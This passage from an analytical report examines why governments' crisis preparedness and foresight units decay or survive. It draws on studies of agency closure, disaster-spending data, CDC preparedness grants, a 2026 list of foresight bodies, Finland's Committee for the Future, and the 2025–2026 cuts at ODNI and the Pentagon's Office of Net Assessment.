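Bennett and Snyder did not rerun the launch data, and they accept that changes to the model can weaken the distortion. Giving older launches less weight, as Madsen and Desai did to estimate retention, might do this. But when Bennett and Snyder used a different method on liver transplants, checking whether a failed operation affected the next few, they found no direct evidence of learning. *Driven to Distraction*, a later paper on failures caused by human error, describes the evidence on whether organisations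 learn from failure as inconclusive. The 89 per cent figure is therefore weak support for the idea that an institution will remember a crisis for a decade.

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler measured how companies changed their activities after an error. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, they used NASA's Challenger (1986) and Columbia (2003) accidents to develop the theory that a serious error makes an organisation focus on safety at the expense of other aims. Over time this focus weakens, and the organisation's return to other aims leads to new errors. They tested the theory on firms that introduced approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004.

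Of the 146 companies, 48 had a serious error in that period, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons or failing to win approval for a new one, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). Afterwards, these companies applied for significantly fewer patents, the researchers' proxy for innovation, and did more drug testing, their proxy for attention to safety. The extra caution then declined. Some of the testing may not have been voluntary, since a company refused approval may need another trial before it can apply again. The data also cover only eight years, so they can't show how much caution remains after ten.

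The researchers attribute forgetting to staff turnover, reorganisation, new executives, pressure from investors and long periods without an error. They see the media, lobby groups and government agencies as pressures against forgetting, which is consistent with Busenberg's argument for sentinel organisations. Polidoro says no company in the sample managed to concentrate equally on safety and its other goals. This difficulty may apply less to a foresight unit, which has one main job, than to the government that funds it, which has many.

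### What voters reward

Governments may let preparedness decline because voters don't reward it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in almost all of the country's 3,141 counties. They separated relief, which pays for help after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood defences, training and emergency planning. Their model allows for national swings and compares each county with itself over time, so a county that always votes for one party does not distort the result.

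Healy and Malhotra found that raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.8 percentage points, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even when the government began and finished a project within one presidential term. Voters responded only to relief paid directly to individuals, not to public projects such as clearing debris. A foresight unit pays individual voters nothing, so protecting its budget should bring a minister little electoral benefit.

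Government spending showed a similar difference. When disaster damage in a county rose, relief spending rose too, but preparedness spending did not change significantly, even though preparedness reduced damage. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. The margin of error for a single cycle runs from less than $2 to about $13, though even the low end is more than the dollar spent. The estimate describes the average project, so additional projects might prevent less damage per dollar.

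Their spending series is one of the longer ones available. Each row of the table below gives federal spending per person over three fiscal years, in January 2008 dollars. The series leaves out every fourth year. The last column adds fire department grants, most of which were connected with terrorism after 2001.

| Three years to September | Major events | Relief | Preparedness, without firefighting | Preparedness, with firefighting |
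|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | | 5.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1992 | Loma Prieta earthquake, 1989; Hurricane Andrew, 1992 | 7.20 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 1996 | Northridge earthquake, 1994 | 37.42 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 2000 | Hurricane Floyd, 1999 | 34.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 |
| 2004 | Terrorist attacks, September 2001 (just before the period) | 68.18 | 0.53 | 3.55 |

After the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew, relief spending rose fivefold while preparedness spending barely changed. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that this was partly because critics of the government's response to both disasters had focused on its failure to help victims afterwards, so the agency put more effort into relief. The government learned from these disasters to pay out faster and more generously.

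After the 2001 terrorist attacks, total preparedness spending doubled, but preparedness for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes fell by two-thirds. Healy and Malhotra think a shift in priorities towards terrorism explains the fall. The spending data end the year before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. A crisis can therefore reduce attention to other dangers, which a study of terrorism spending alone would miss.

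These results come from federal spending in one country. They show what a government stood to gain in votes, but a foresight unit costs so little that a minister may keep or close it for reasons unrelated to elections.

### Preparedness grants since 2002

People who work on epidemics call the boom and bust in prevention spending "panic and neglect". The editorial *Breaking the cycle of panic and neglect* (2025) urges governments to end the cycle after Covid-19. It gives no figures, but American grants for public health emergencies allow a partial check of this pattern.

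The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) grants to 62 state, local and territorial health departments. The grants pay for work such as laboratory testing, disease surveillance and emergency management. According to the CDC (2026), these departments receive no other federal money for public health preparedness. Congress greatly expanded preparedness funding after the September 11 attacks of 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed.

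*Public Health Preparedness*, a CDC report, lists the grants for each state from 2002 to 2007. The table below shows two of these grants in millions of dollars, first in nominal dollars and then in 2007 dollars, adjusted using the US consumer price index.

| Fiscal year | Events | Alabama, cash | Alabama, 2007 prices | Alaska, cash | Alaska, 2007 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | First year after the 2001 attacks | 14.9 | 17.2 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
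| 2003 | SARS | 15.6 | 17.6 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| 2004 | | 12.9 | 14.2 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 14.4 | 15.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| 2006 | | 14.8 | 15.2 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| 2007 | | 13.0 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Alabama and Alaska each lost about a fifth of their grant, after inflation, in the year after SARS. Some of the money came back in 2005 and 2006, but by 2007 Alabama's grant was 26 per cent below its peak and Alaska's 21 per cent below. The fall was slower than complete decay at a four-year rate would produce, but six years are too few to show whether the grants were levelling off at a higher floor or still slowly decaying. Two states are also an imperfect guide to the whole country. Arizona's grant dipped in 2004 too, but by 2006 it was larger than in 2002 even after inflation.

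US public health preparedness grants totalled more than $584 million in 2013, according to *FY2013 PHEP Funding*, a summary from the Department of Health and Human Services. By 2025, after the Ebola epidemic and Covid-19, they had risen to $735 million, according to Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026). That is 26 per cent more in cash, but consumer prices rose by about 38 per cent over the same period, so the programme's real value fell by roughly 9 per cent. Funding stayed at $735 million in 2026, another small cut after inflation.

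The true fall since 2013 may be larger, because the 2013 figure counts money awarded to health departments, while the later figures are budget lines from which the CDC may keep a share. Automatic cuts across the government also made federal spending unusually low in 2013. The grants don't capture the whole surge in Covid funding, because Congress also gave health departments a great deal of money through separate emergency programmes. The grants are a better guide to baseline funding, which the pandemic does not seem to have raised.

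The fact sheet lists no presidential request for the grants in 2027. Trust for America's Health, a nonprofit that campaigns for public health funding, wants Congress to provide $1 billion, partly to restore capacity.

The grants also show why spending is a poor measure of use. In an earlier fact sheet, Trust for America's Health (2023) credits them with helping health departments to open emergency operations centres, run medical warehouses and coordinate mass vaccination during Covid-19. If this is right, the money bought capacity that departments used. But the organisation wants the grants to grow. Its account also covers operations that began during the emergency, so it does not show whether a warning from a grant-funded official changed any decision before the pandemic.

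## Counts of foresight units and studies of how long agencies live

An agency's survival is easier to count than its funding, and political scientists have been counting American federal agencies since the 1970s. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only 27 of the older group, about 15 per cent, had disappeared. If foresight offices survived at that rate, the main difficulty would be setting them up.

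Kaufman's comparison missed many closures, because an agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943 would not appear in either of the two years he compared. He also counted only agencies inside the executive departments, which tend to do work that any state needs. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) filled the gap using an appendix to the US government's manual that lists agencies that ceased to exist after 1933. Of 426 agencies created from 1946 onwards, 251 had closed by the end of 1997. Lewis gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

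Lewis counted an agency as closed if it disappeared along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. The work of closed agencies often continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Closure figures therefore overstate how much government work stops. They also leave out deep cuts, because an agency with a tenth of its old budget still counts as open.

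### When the risk is highest

Anthony Downs, who described the issue-attention cycle, also argued that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. If so, an office would be most at risk in its first year. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested this on 398 of the same agencies, leaving out those that Congress or the president had meant to be temporary. Of these, 227 closed over a combined 6,299 years of existence, an average of 3.6 per cent a year. The risk was fairly low in the first year, peaked at about five years and then mostly fell. In some versions of the model the peak came as late as 12 years, so the exact age is uncertain.

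Their explanation is that politicians create an agency without knowing whether it will do its job or follow their wishes. They learn mostly from rare bad news, such as a scandal or a conspicuous failure. Each event lowers their opinion of the agency, and they close it when that opinion falls below some threshold. The threshold is low because closing an agency is hard to reverse and has immediate costs, such as severance pay and setting up a replacement. An agency that never produces bad news may therefore last indefinitely.

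Foresight units rarely make news. A conspicuous failure for one would be a disaster it did not foresee, so under this theory a unit should be fairly safe in quiet years and at risk just after the next crisis. Atrophy of vigilance would instead suggest that units are lost in the quiet years. Both could be right if a unit's budget shrinks in quiet years and a new crisis prompts ministers to replace it.

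Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies closed less often when the federal deficit was large, which they attribute to the immediate cost of closing one. The effect weakened when they allowed for the number of new agencies opening in the same year. A large deficit probably offers little protection to a foresight unit with ten staff, which is cheap to close. The study covers only legal closures, so it cannot show whether agencies that stayed open during deficits lost staff instead.

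### Laws, parties and ministers

Lewis found that agencies with a founding statute were about half as likely to close as those created by presidential or departmental order. Congress has to vote to abolish an agency created by statute, and the agency has allies on the committees that wrote the law. The risk of closure rose by about 67 per cent when the president came from a different party than the president in office at the agency's creation. It more than tripled when one party had controlled the presidency and Congress at the agency's creation and the other party later controlled both.

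Congress created the US Office of Technology Assessment by statute but ended its funding after Republicans took control. Republicans justified the cut as a way to save money, but many also resented the office's move into subjects such as health care, according to Carpenter and Lewis. The previous Democratic majority had overlooked that expansion.

In Britain, where the prime minister's party usually controls parliament, individual ministers seem to matter as well. *The politics of agency death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016) followed the executive agencies that carried out government services between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close, and the replacements performed no better. Agencies that depended less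 on the government budget were somewhat less likely to close.

O'Leary (2015) studied one round of closures, the British coalition government's 2010 review of public bodies. Advisory bodies were five times more likely than other types to be listed for abolition or merger. A change of party in power made no significant difference, which seems to contradict the study of executive agencies, but a government reviewing hundreds of bodies at once may care more about their type than about who founded them. The result on advisory bodies is more worrying for foresight units, since most of them only advise. Lewis left advisory commissions out of his American data, so his closure rates may be too low for foresight units.

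### Agencies that began in a crisis

None of these studies separates agencies created because of a crisis from the rest. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) come closest in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, which follows 63 federal organisations that opened between 1933 and 1936, in President Roosevelt's first term, when the government was fighting the Depression. Thirty-four (54 per cent) closed within 12 years, and 16 (25 per cent) still existed in 2007.

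Few of the organisations closed in middle age. Nineteen lasted five years or less, and twenty lasted at least fifty. The proportion still open falls steeply for about twenty years and then levels off at about a quarter. Capacity follows a similar curve in the decay formula when there is a permanent floor. A founder in 1935 could not easily have predicted which organisations would survive.

Boin and colleagues compare the 54 per cent with an early closure rate of 49 per cent among Lewis's later agencies. Organisations created in a crisis therefore did not last longer than ordinary ones. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because eight existed to relieve poverty and unemployment during the Depression, and these lasted eight years on average. If all eight closed within 12 years, 47 per cent of the other 55 closed over the same period, which is close to the ordinary rate. The organisations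 were also young when the Second World War came, and Lewis found that agencies close about two and a half times as often in wartime.

Party conflict explains little here, since Democratic presidents and Congresses closed 83 per cent of the New Deal organisations that closed. The effect of legal basis is less clear. Organisations with a founding law had lasted 37 years on average and the others 23, but this difference disappeared when the researchers allowed for other features, such as the type of work. Organisations outside any department were more likely to close in their first five or six years and less likely to afterwards. Busenberg's sentinel organisations need independence to do their job, so a new one may be vulnerable until it has gathered its own supporters.

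### Seventy-nine bodies in 52 countries

No comparable study of foresight units exists. The best available evidence is a list by the futurist Ross Dawson, *Government Foresight Programs Around the World* (2026, updated in September), which covers 79 bodies in 52 countries.

| Type of body | Number | When they opened |
|---|---|---|
| Units inside the executive | 39 | 18 since 2020, 6 before 2000 |
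| Publicly funded institutes | 16 | 6 before 2000 |
| Intergovernmental bodies | 13 | mostly since 2010 |
| Parliamentary bodies | 6 | 1987 to 2018 |
| Commissioners for future generations | 5 | 1986 to 2016 |

All of the new parliamentary bodies and commissioners on the list predate the pandemic. The national bodies that opened since 2020 are the 18 executive units and two institutes, and a government can usually close an executive unit without a vote in parliament. If the pandemic led governments to take foresight more seriously, few seem to have given their foresight bodies a legal basis that makes them hard to close.

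The 39 executive units are a mixed group that includes Indonesia's whole planning ministry, which dates from 1963, and a Colombian planning office that added the word for foresight to its name. They also include Botswana's planning commission, although an assessment in July 2025 found that foresight "remains a novel concept" in the country. Guatemala's entry is its national planning secretariat, dated 2025, the year its guidelines began to require sector plans of at least ten years. Without these four, 16 of the 35 remaining units are recent, which is again 46 per cent, so loose definitions don't explain the large share of new units.

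The dates are also approximate. The list says Portugal's planning and foresight centre opened in 2022, but Monteiro and Dal Borgo, who worked with its staff, give March 2021. Both dates fall after the start of the pandemic. Brazil's entry is a bigger problem because the list counts the planning secretariat as new in 2023, although it took over long-term planning from a Special Secretariat for Strategic Affairs that the government had just closed. Part of the apparent growth is therefore replacement.

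Ross Dawson presents the list as evidence of foresight's growth and notes that it is much longer than the previous edition, but the added length may only reflect a more thorough search. The list still omits some known work, such as that of the foresight unit in Malta's education ministry and the Dutch environmental agency with dozens of staff on foresight projects. The compiler also mentions only a few bodies that no longer exist, so the list alone is not enough to calculate a closure rate.

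He describes only a few closures. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, with the power to review bills and attach opinions to them. The commission stopped work when its commissioner's term ended in 2006 and nobody appointed a successor, but parliament did not vote to dissolve it until December 2010. For those four years it existed only in law, an extreme case of hollowing out. In May 2025 Germany moved its cross-government foresight work from the Chancellery to a new ministry for digital affairs, where it may continue, but further from the head of government.

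Ross Dawson concludes that law and funding determine which bodies survive. Peru's planning centre, which has a legal mandate and has lasted through repeated changes of government, supports this conclusion. So does New Zealand, where departments published a second round of the long-term briefings that the 2020 law requires. The Israeli case shows that a legal mandate can fail if it depends on someone making an appointment.

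The argument about funding rests on Finland's innovation fund, Sitra, which has had its own endowment since 1967, and on the age of the 16 funded institutes. Six of these institutes predate 2000, compared with six of the 39 executive units. But Sitra is the only one the list describes as endowed, and several of the others are state research institutes that may well depend on the annual budget. Governments may also have founded more institutes than executive units in earlier decades. The British finding on financial autonomy is better evidence for this argument.

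### Why a list of survivors looks young

Eighteen of 39 executive units, or 46 per cent, have opened since the start of 2020. This share alone does not show that Covid-19 caused a surge. Any list of surviving organisations contains many young ones, because older ones have had more time to close.

Steady rates of opening and closure could produce the current list without any pandemic effect. If governments open units at a steady rate and a constant fraction h closes each year, the share of surviving units younger than T years is 1 − e^(−hT). For the 6.7 years from January 2020 to September 2026, that share is 46 per cent if h is 0.092, or about 9 per cent a year. At that closure rate, governments worldwide would have to open 3.6 units a year to keep 39 in existence. They would have opened 24 since 2020, and 18 of those would still be open.

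The ages of the other units provide a partial check. The last column of this table shows how many units in a list of 39 would come from each period under the same assumptions.

| Opened | Units on the list | Expected with no surge |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 6 | 3 |
| 2000 to 2009 | 5 | 5 |
| 2010 to 2019 | 5 | 13 |
| 2020 to September 2026 | 18 | 18 |
| No date | 5 | |

The figures for the latest period match by design, so the useful comparison is in the 2010s, where the list has 5 units instead of 13. If all five undated units also opened in that decade, the count would be 10 instead of 13, a difference that could easily be chance. If they are older, governments probably did open units faster after 2020.

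The closure rate matters even more. If foresight units closed at 3.6 per cent a year, like the average American agency, only 21 per cent of surviving units would have opened since 2020. That would be 8 units, leaving 10 that need another explanation. If they closed at about 6.5 per cent a year, as the New Deal organisations did in their first 12 years, the expected number would be 14, leaving 4 to explain. Advisory bodies may close faster than either group.

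A small check suggests that 9 per cent is too high for established units. Researchers for the OECD or the School of International Futures described foresight bodies in Canada, Estonia, Finland, Singapore and Spain in 2021, and all five are on the 2026 list. The chance of all five surviving five years would be about 10 per cent if 9 per cent of units closed each year, and about 40 per cent if 3.6 per cent did. But the researchers had looked for well-established systems, so these units were more likely than most to survive.

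Even if the founding of new units did surge after 2020, the pandemic need not be the cause. Only three of the 18 units date from 2020 or 2021, while six date from 2025. Kingdon's policy windows close quickly, so five years would be a long delay for a response to the pandemic. The list's descriptions of the units never mention Covid-19, and five mention artificial intelligence. These descriptions cover current work, which can differ from the founders' reasons, but they don't support the pandemic explanation. At most, the list shows that governments have many young foresight units, whose risk of closure is highest now or in the years ahead.

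### Whether governments use the units

International organisations that advise governments on foresight mostly agree that foresight units have little influence. Maharjan (2026), in a policy brief for the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs, writes that most units remain isolated from core government decision-making. He blames weak institutional design, which he thinks shows most clearly in timing, because foresight looks far ahead while governments work to annual budgets and elections every few years. He recommends a permanent budget line for a small core team and a senior official who links it to planning and budgeting. He bases his claim about most units on examples and earlier guidance, not a survey.

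A Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft study for the German Federal Chancellery, which the OECD's *Building Anticipatory Capacity with Strategic Foresight in Government* summarises, found wide support among officials for making foresight a regular part of government. But it also found that departments kept to their own areas of responsibility, and that officials produced knowledge about the future that did not reach policy because managers had too little contact with the staff doing the work.

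The same researchers, Priebe, Veit and Warnke, later concluded that founding units and giving them money "does not necessarily lead to proactive and forward-looking policymaking". They call the problem loose coupling, meaning that foresight and policymaking go on side by side with few connections. They look for connections in organisations, rules, officials' shared expectations, and habits of thought. Germany's progress was mostly in organisations. Coalition agreements mentioned foresight and led to new units, but no binding rule required every ministry to use foresight, and officials did not see it as a normal part of making policy.

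We would expect this from the four tests of durability. A government can open an office within months, but regular use of it depends on hundreds of officials who had no part in that decision and have practical reasons for ignoring it. Monteiro and Dal Borgo list barriers that include short-term thinking, aversion to risk, a shortage of skills, and reports that arrive too late or are hard for decision-makers to use. They add that governments seldom evaluate their foresight work, which helps explain why the evidence on use is so thin.

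The OECD suggests another cause, which is that governments often copy the structures of a few famous examples without adapting them to their own administration. A copied unit may have the right name and reporting line but no minister who wants its advice. This could be common after a crisis, when a minister needs to announce something soon and has an admired foreign model to copy.

The agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it seems. The OECD draws on the School of International Futures, and Maharjan cites the OECD, so they share many of the same examples. All of them also recommend closer links between foresight and planning, and a diagnosis of isolation supports that recommendation. None measured how much foresight was used before and after a crisis. Isolation may result from decay, but the units may equally have been isolated since they opened.

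### Finland's Committee for the Future

The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future, which dates from 1993, is the oldest foresight body of any national parliament on the 2026 list. Finland was then in a recession that had cut its output by about a tenth in three years, partly because trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed. Members of parliament wanted the government to explain where the country was heading, and the government agreed to produce a report on the future. A temporary committee was set up to prepare parliament's reply to the report, and parliament made it permanent in 2000.

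The committee has 17 members, all sitting politicians, and still prepares parliament's response to the government's report. Because the government has to write the report and somebody in parliament has to answer it, the committee has work to do every parliamentary term, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Israel's commission could comment on bills, but nobody depended on its comments, so parliament could leave the post empty without much inconvenience.

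The Finnish committee's membership probably also helps it last. Parties hold seats roughly in proportion to their strength in parliament, so a new majority gains control of the committee and has little reason to see it as a predecessor's project. Lewis's results suggest why this matters. A unit in a prime minister's office lacks this protection because only one side controls it. Civil servants also write reviews of long-term problems before each Finnish election, which every party can read, and these carry some of the work from one government to the next.

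Such longevity is unusual. The OECD reports that futures committees often lose priority or shut down after a period of work, and gives the example of KOMET, a Swedish government committee on technology that began in 2018. KOMET had a limited mandate, whereas the Finnish committee began with a temporary mandate and became a permanent standing committee of parliament within seven years. In the decay formula, this change turned part of the surge into a floor.

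The committee has succeeded mainly in surviving and producing work, but the OECD found little foresight in the ministries' strategic plans in 2022. The recession was also not the only reason for the committee's creation. Finland had founded Sitra in 1967, during a period of growth, so it was already interested in long-term questions before the crisis. The recession may have mainly affected when parliament acted.

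## Security foresight after the terror attacks of 2001

Finland's parliament made its futures committee permanent after a recession. The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 led to much larger changes in the United States, where Congress created an office to coordinate all the intelligence agencies. Singapore responded on a smaller scale, with a programme to scan for new threats. By December 2026 the American office had lost about half its staff and closed its group for studying the long-term future, while Singapore still had a foresight centre in the prime minister's office.

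### The failure of imagination

The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks, reported in July 2004. It found failures of imagination, policy, capability and management, and considered the first the most important. There had been hints of such an attack. In 1994 Algerian militants hijacked an Air France jet and may have meant to crash it in Paris, and in 1995 a captured terrorist told police in the Philippines about an idea to fly a plane into the CIA's headquarters.

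Even so, the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had never analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. The commission argued that if it had, analysts would have seen that the main obstacle was finding someone who was willing to die and could fly a large jet. Suspicious people taking lessons on large jets would then have been an obvious warning sign.

The 9/11 Commission recommended "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". It modelled this on the method that American agencies developed after Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Analysts imagine how an enemy might attack, identify the signs that would reveal the attack, and collect intelligence on those signs. The government then prepares defences against the most dangerous possibilities. The first step is foresight, and watching for the signs is the job of an early-warning office.

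Within days of the attacks, CIA director George Tenet set up a small group called the Red Cell to write short papers that challenged what other analysts thought. One paper, which WikiLeaks published in 2010, considered what would happen if foreign governments came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. In 2004 Congress made the new director of national intelligence responsible for ensuring that agencies do this kind of alternative analysis, though the law does not require the CIA to keep the Red Cell.

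The CIA's Red Cell was still working more than a decade after the attacks. By then about half of the New Deal organisations that Boin and colleagues studied had closed. But the CIA keeps the group's papers, staff numbers and budget secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it remains or whether its readers act on what it writes.

### The office that Congress created

The same 2004 law created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The commission had found that the agencies held separate pieces of information about the plot but did not combine them, so ODNI's main job is to coordinate the 18 intelligence agencies. Foresight has always been a small part of its work.

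Three parts of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) matter most for foresight. The National Counterterrorism Center analyses terrorist threats and comes closest to being an early-warning office. Smaller centres came to cover weapons proliferation and biological threats, cyberattacks, and foreign attempts to influence the American public. The National Intelligence Council, which is older than ODNI, writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, and until 2025 its Strategic Futures Group studied how the world might change over the next twenty years.

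In its first fifteen years, ODNI showed no sign of the atrophy of vigilance that Freudenburg's theory predicts. The Washington Times (2020) put its staff at between 1,700 and 2,000, and ODNI said the number had been steady since 2005. The counterterrorism center had grown from about 500 people to about 1,000 in ten years. With the four-year decay time used earlier, only 2 per cent of the extra staff would have been left after fifteen years. But the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq and later terrorist attacks continued to give the office reasons to exist, so its early record doesn't show that the 2001 attacks alone kept it at full size.

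ODNI shrank suddenly in 2025. It had nearly 2,000 employees when Tulsi Gabbard became director in February, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff*. By mid-August it had about 1,500, and on 20 August she announced a reorganisation that would leave about 1,300. That is a cut of 35 per cent, although Tucker and Madhani (2025) reported 40 per cent in *Gabbard announces 40% cut to workforce at key U.S. intelligence office*, and ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the plan promised "nearly 50%".

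The plan moved the main work of the three smaller centres into the National Intelligence Council and another part of ODNI. The official reason was duplication, since the council already followed foreign influence, weapons and cyber threats. A further reason applied to the proliferation centre, which opened in 2005 and took on biosecurity during the Covid-19 pandemic. Gabbard's office now considered global health well outside its core mission, so the centre lost the task within about five years of the crisis that had prompted it.

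ODNI expected to save at least $700 million a year. It itemised $86 million of this, about an eighth: $7 million from the foreign influence centre, $29 million from the proliferation centre, $10 million from the cyber centre and $40 million from closing the National Intelligence University, which trained intelligence staff. Closing the smaller warning centres therefore contributed little to the promised savings.

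Gabbard left in June 2026, and President Trump appointed Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no background in national security, as acting director. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) reported that, according to data the administration gave Congress, ODNI had lost about 200 more people since 1 June, which would leave about 1,100. Pulte then announced a fifth round of dismissals and claimed to have cut staff by about 30 per cent in a few weeks, which would leave about 900. The exact number is classified.

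The cuts were uneven. Griffin writes in *Estimating the estimators* that Pulte began with layoffs at the counterterrorism center, but officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the center had not been significantly affected. The National Intelligence Council lost about 20 people, including the senior officers responsible for analysis of Russia, China and Europe. Less than a year earlier, ODNI had justified absorbing the smaller centers by pointing out that the council did the same work.

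The pattern fits Birkland's argument about organised specialists. Terrorism has a large professional community, a centre that Congress established by law, and a widely remembered attack. Fewer people outside government would notice if the council's general analysts were gone.

### Whether the office was too big

Supporters of the cuts at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) have a reasonable case. The 9/11 Commission had wanted the new intelligence director to have a fairly small staff of several hundred. *Fifth Round of Layoffs at ODNI Under Acting Director* (Suciu, 2026) reports that Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a cap of 650 full-time staff. A source told CBS News that the people removed in June had no tasks or only outdated ones (*ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*, 2026). Many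 of those whom Pulte described as dismissed had gone back to the agencies that had lent them to ODNI.

*Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil* reports broad agreement in both parties that the office had grown too large. Mike Casey, a former head of its counterintelligence office, accepted that some parts had, but objected that the directors had dismissed people without reconsidering what the office should do. An American official told the reporters that the council was "severely understaffed" and that recruiting had become harder, even for posts the administration might want to keep.

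Jay Clayton, a former prosecutor and financial regulator, became director on 3 August 2026. According to *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026), which drew on reporting by The New York Times, he wanted to return the office to its "traditional" functions, such as coordinating the agencies. In November, NBC News reported that he was asking some of the staff who had been sent back to other agencies to return (Political Wire, *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts*, 2026). It is too early to know how many will.

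One of the office's senior officials told reporters in 2025 that Trump had discussed closing it with Gabbard since before he returned to the White House. Gabbard's review concluded that the office was still useful, and closing it would have needed a vote in Congress, while shrinking it did not. The office was hollowed out, like the hypothetical Office for Emerging Threats, but a deliberate political decision caused this, and the quiet years before had done little damage.

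Whether anyone uses the work is harder to judge. Lillis and colleagues describe the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, as the president's main adviser on intelligence, a role that the 2004 law gave to the director of national intelligence. In March 2026, after the United States had attacked Iran, the Washington Post reported that the National Intelligence Council had judged that even a large-scale assault was unlikely to bring down the Iranian government. According to Griffin, the administration would not say whether Trump had been briefed on this assessment before the operation. The council had done its job, but there is no evidence that its warning reached him in time.

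### The end of Global Trends

The National Intelligence Council's best-known foresight work, the *Global Trends* series, predates the 2001 attacks. The council published the first report in 1997 and a new edition every four or five years, usually in time for an incoming president. Each looked fifteen to twenty years ahead. The School of International Futures called the series a "bedrock document" for American foresight and noted that other governments used it too. The Strategic Futures Group signed the most recent edition, *Global Trends* (2021).

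Gabbard closed the group in August 2025 and cancelled the next edition, which its staff had already drafted. ODNI accused the group of neglecting its purpose and of letting officials use it "to push a partisan political agenda". It also claimed that the draft violated professional analytic standards and ran counter to the president's national security priorities. The last two charges differ, because a forecast can be sound and still be unwelcome to a president. ODNI's fact sheet lists no specific error in the draft.

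Critics answered that the format made partisanship unlikely. Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence analyst, argues in The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that the reports were further from current policy debates than almost anything else the agencies produced. They described possible problems without recommending solutions, and earlier editions had raised the possibility of a global pandemic. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the series had pursued a political agenda, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Gregory Treverton, a former chairman of the council, wrote that he had not known the politics of most of his staff.

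All three have been officials in the system they are defending, and Sullivan served the previous president. Since the draft is not public, outsiders cannot check whether it fell below professional standards. But former officials told The New York Times that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Gabbard described the draft as contrary to the president's priorities, which makes that explanation more plausible.

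Suspicion of supposedly neutral analysts is also much older than this dispute. Griffin quotes Paul Wolfowitz, later a senior Pentagon official, complaining in 1995 that analysts' claim to special authority could hide ignorance or policy bias. A foresight unit is especially open to this complaint because its readers cannot check a claim about 2045 against the facts, and because someone has to choose which dangers to include.

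Gabbard's other instructions suggest that she also objected to looking so far ahead. She told IARPA, the agencies' research arm, to invest in solutions to near-term problems rather than long-term concepts that might never matter. The Center for Climate & Security (2026), a group that campaigns on climate risks, warned that losing the capacity to analyse future trends would leave the country with a blind spot on subjects such as public health and artificial intelligence. Clayton's reported changes do not include reopening the Strategic Futures Group. If a later president wanted the report back, a new team would need months to prepare it, and the start of the new administration, when the report is most useful, could have passed by then.

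### The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment

The Office of Net Assessment, another foresight body, predates ODNI and was not created in response to a terrorist attack. It began in 1973 to compare American and Soviet military strength and identify where each side was gaining. Andrew Marshall ran it for more than forty years. The office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of about $20 million, but it sent its findings straight to the Pentagon's leaders so that other officials could not water them down, according to CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025).

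On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo closing the Office of Net Assessment, reassigning all its staff and ending all its contracts. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* reports that the memo also asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild the office in line with his priorities. Hegseth seems to have since restored the office but downgraded it, based on a Washington Post headline of 24 October 2025 cited in Kris Yotam's wiki's *Office of Net Assessment*.

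Here too, politics was at least part of the reason for closing the office, according to RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies. The day after the order, a Pentagon social media account accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax", the administration's name for claims that Trump's 2016 campaign worked with Russia.

An older complaint concerned the office's output. In February 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, asked for information on the net assessments the office had produced since 2007 and accused it of financial waste. The office's defenders reply that its analysts saw China as a future military rival in the 1990s, when few others in Washington did. Washington think tanks did paid research for the office, so some of the praise comes from people with an interest in its survival.

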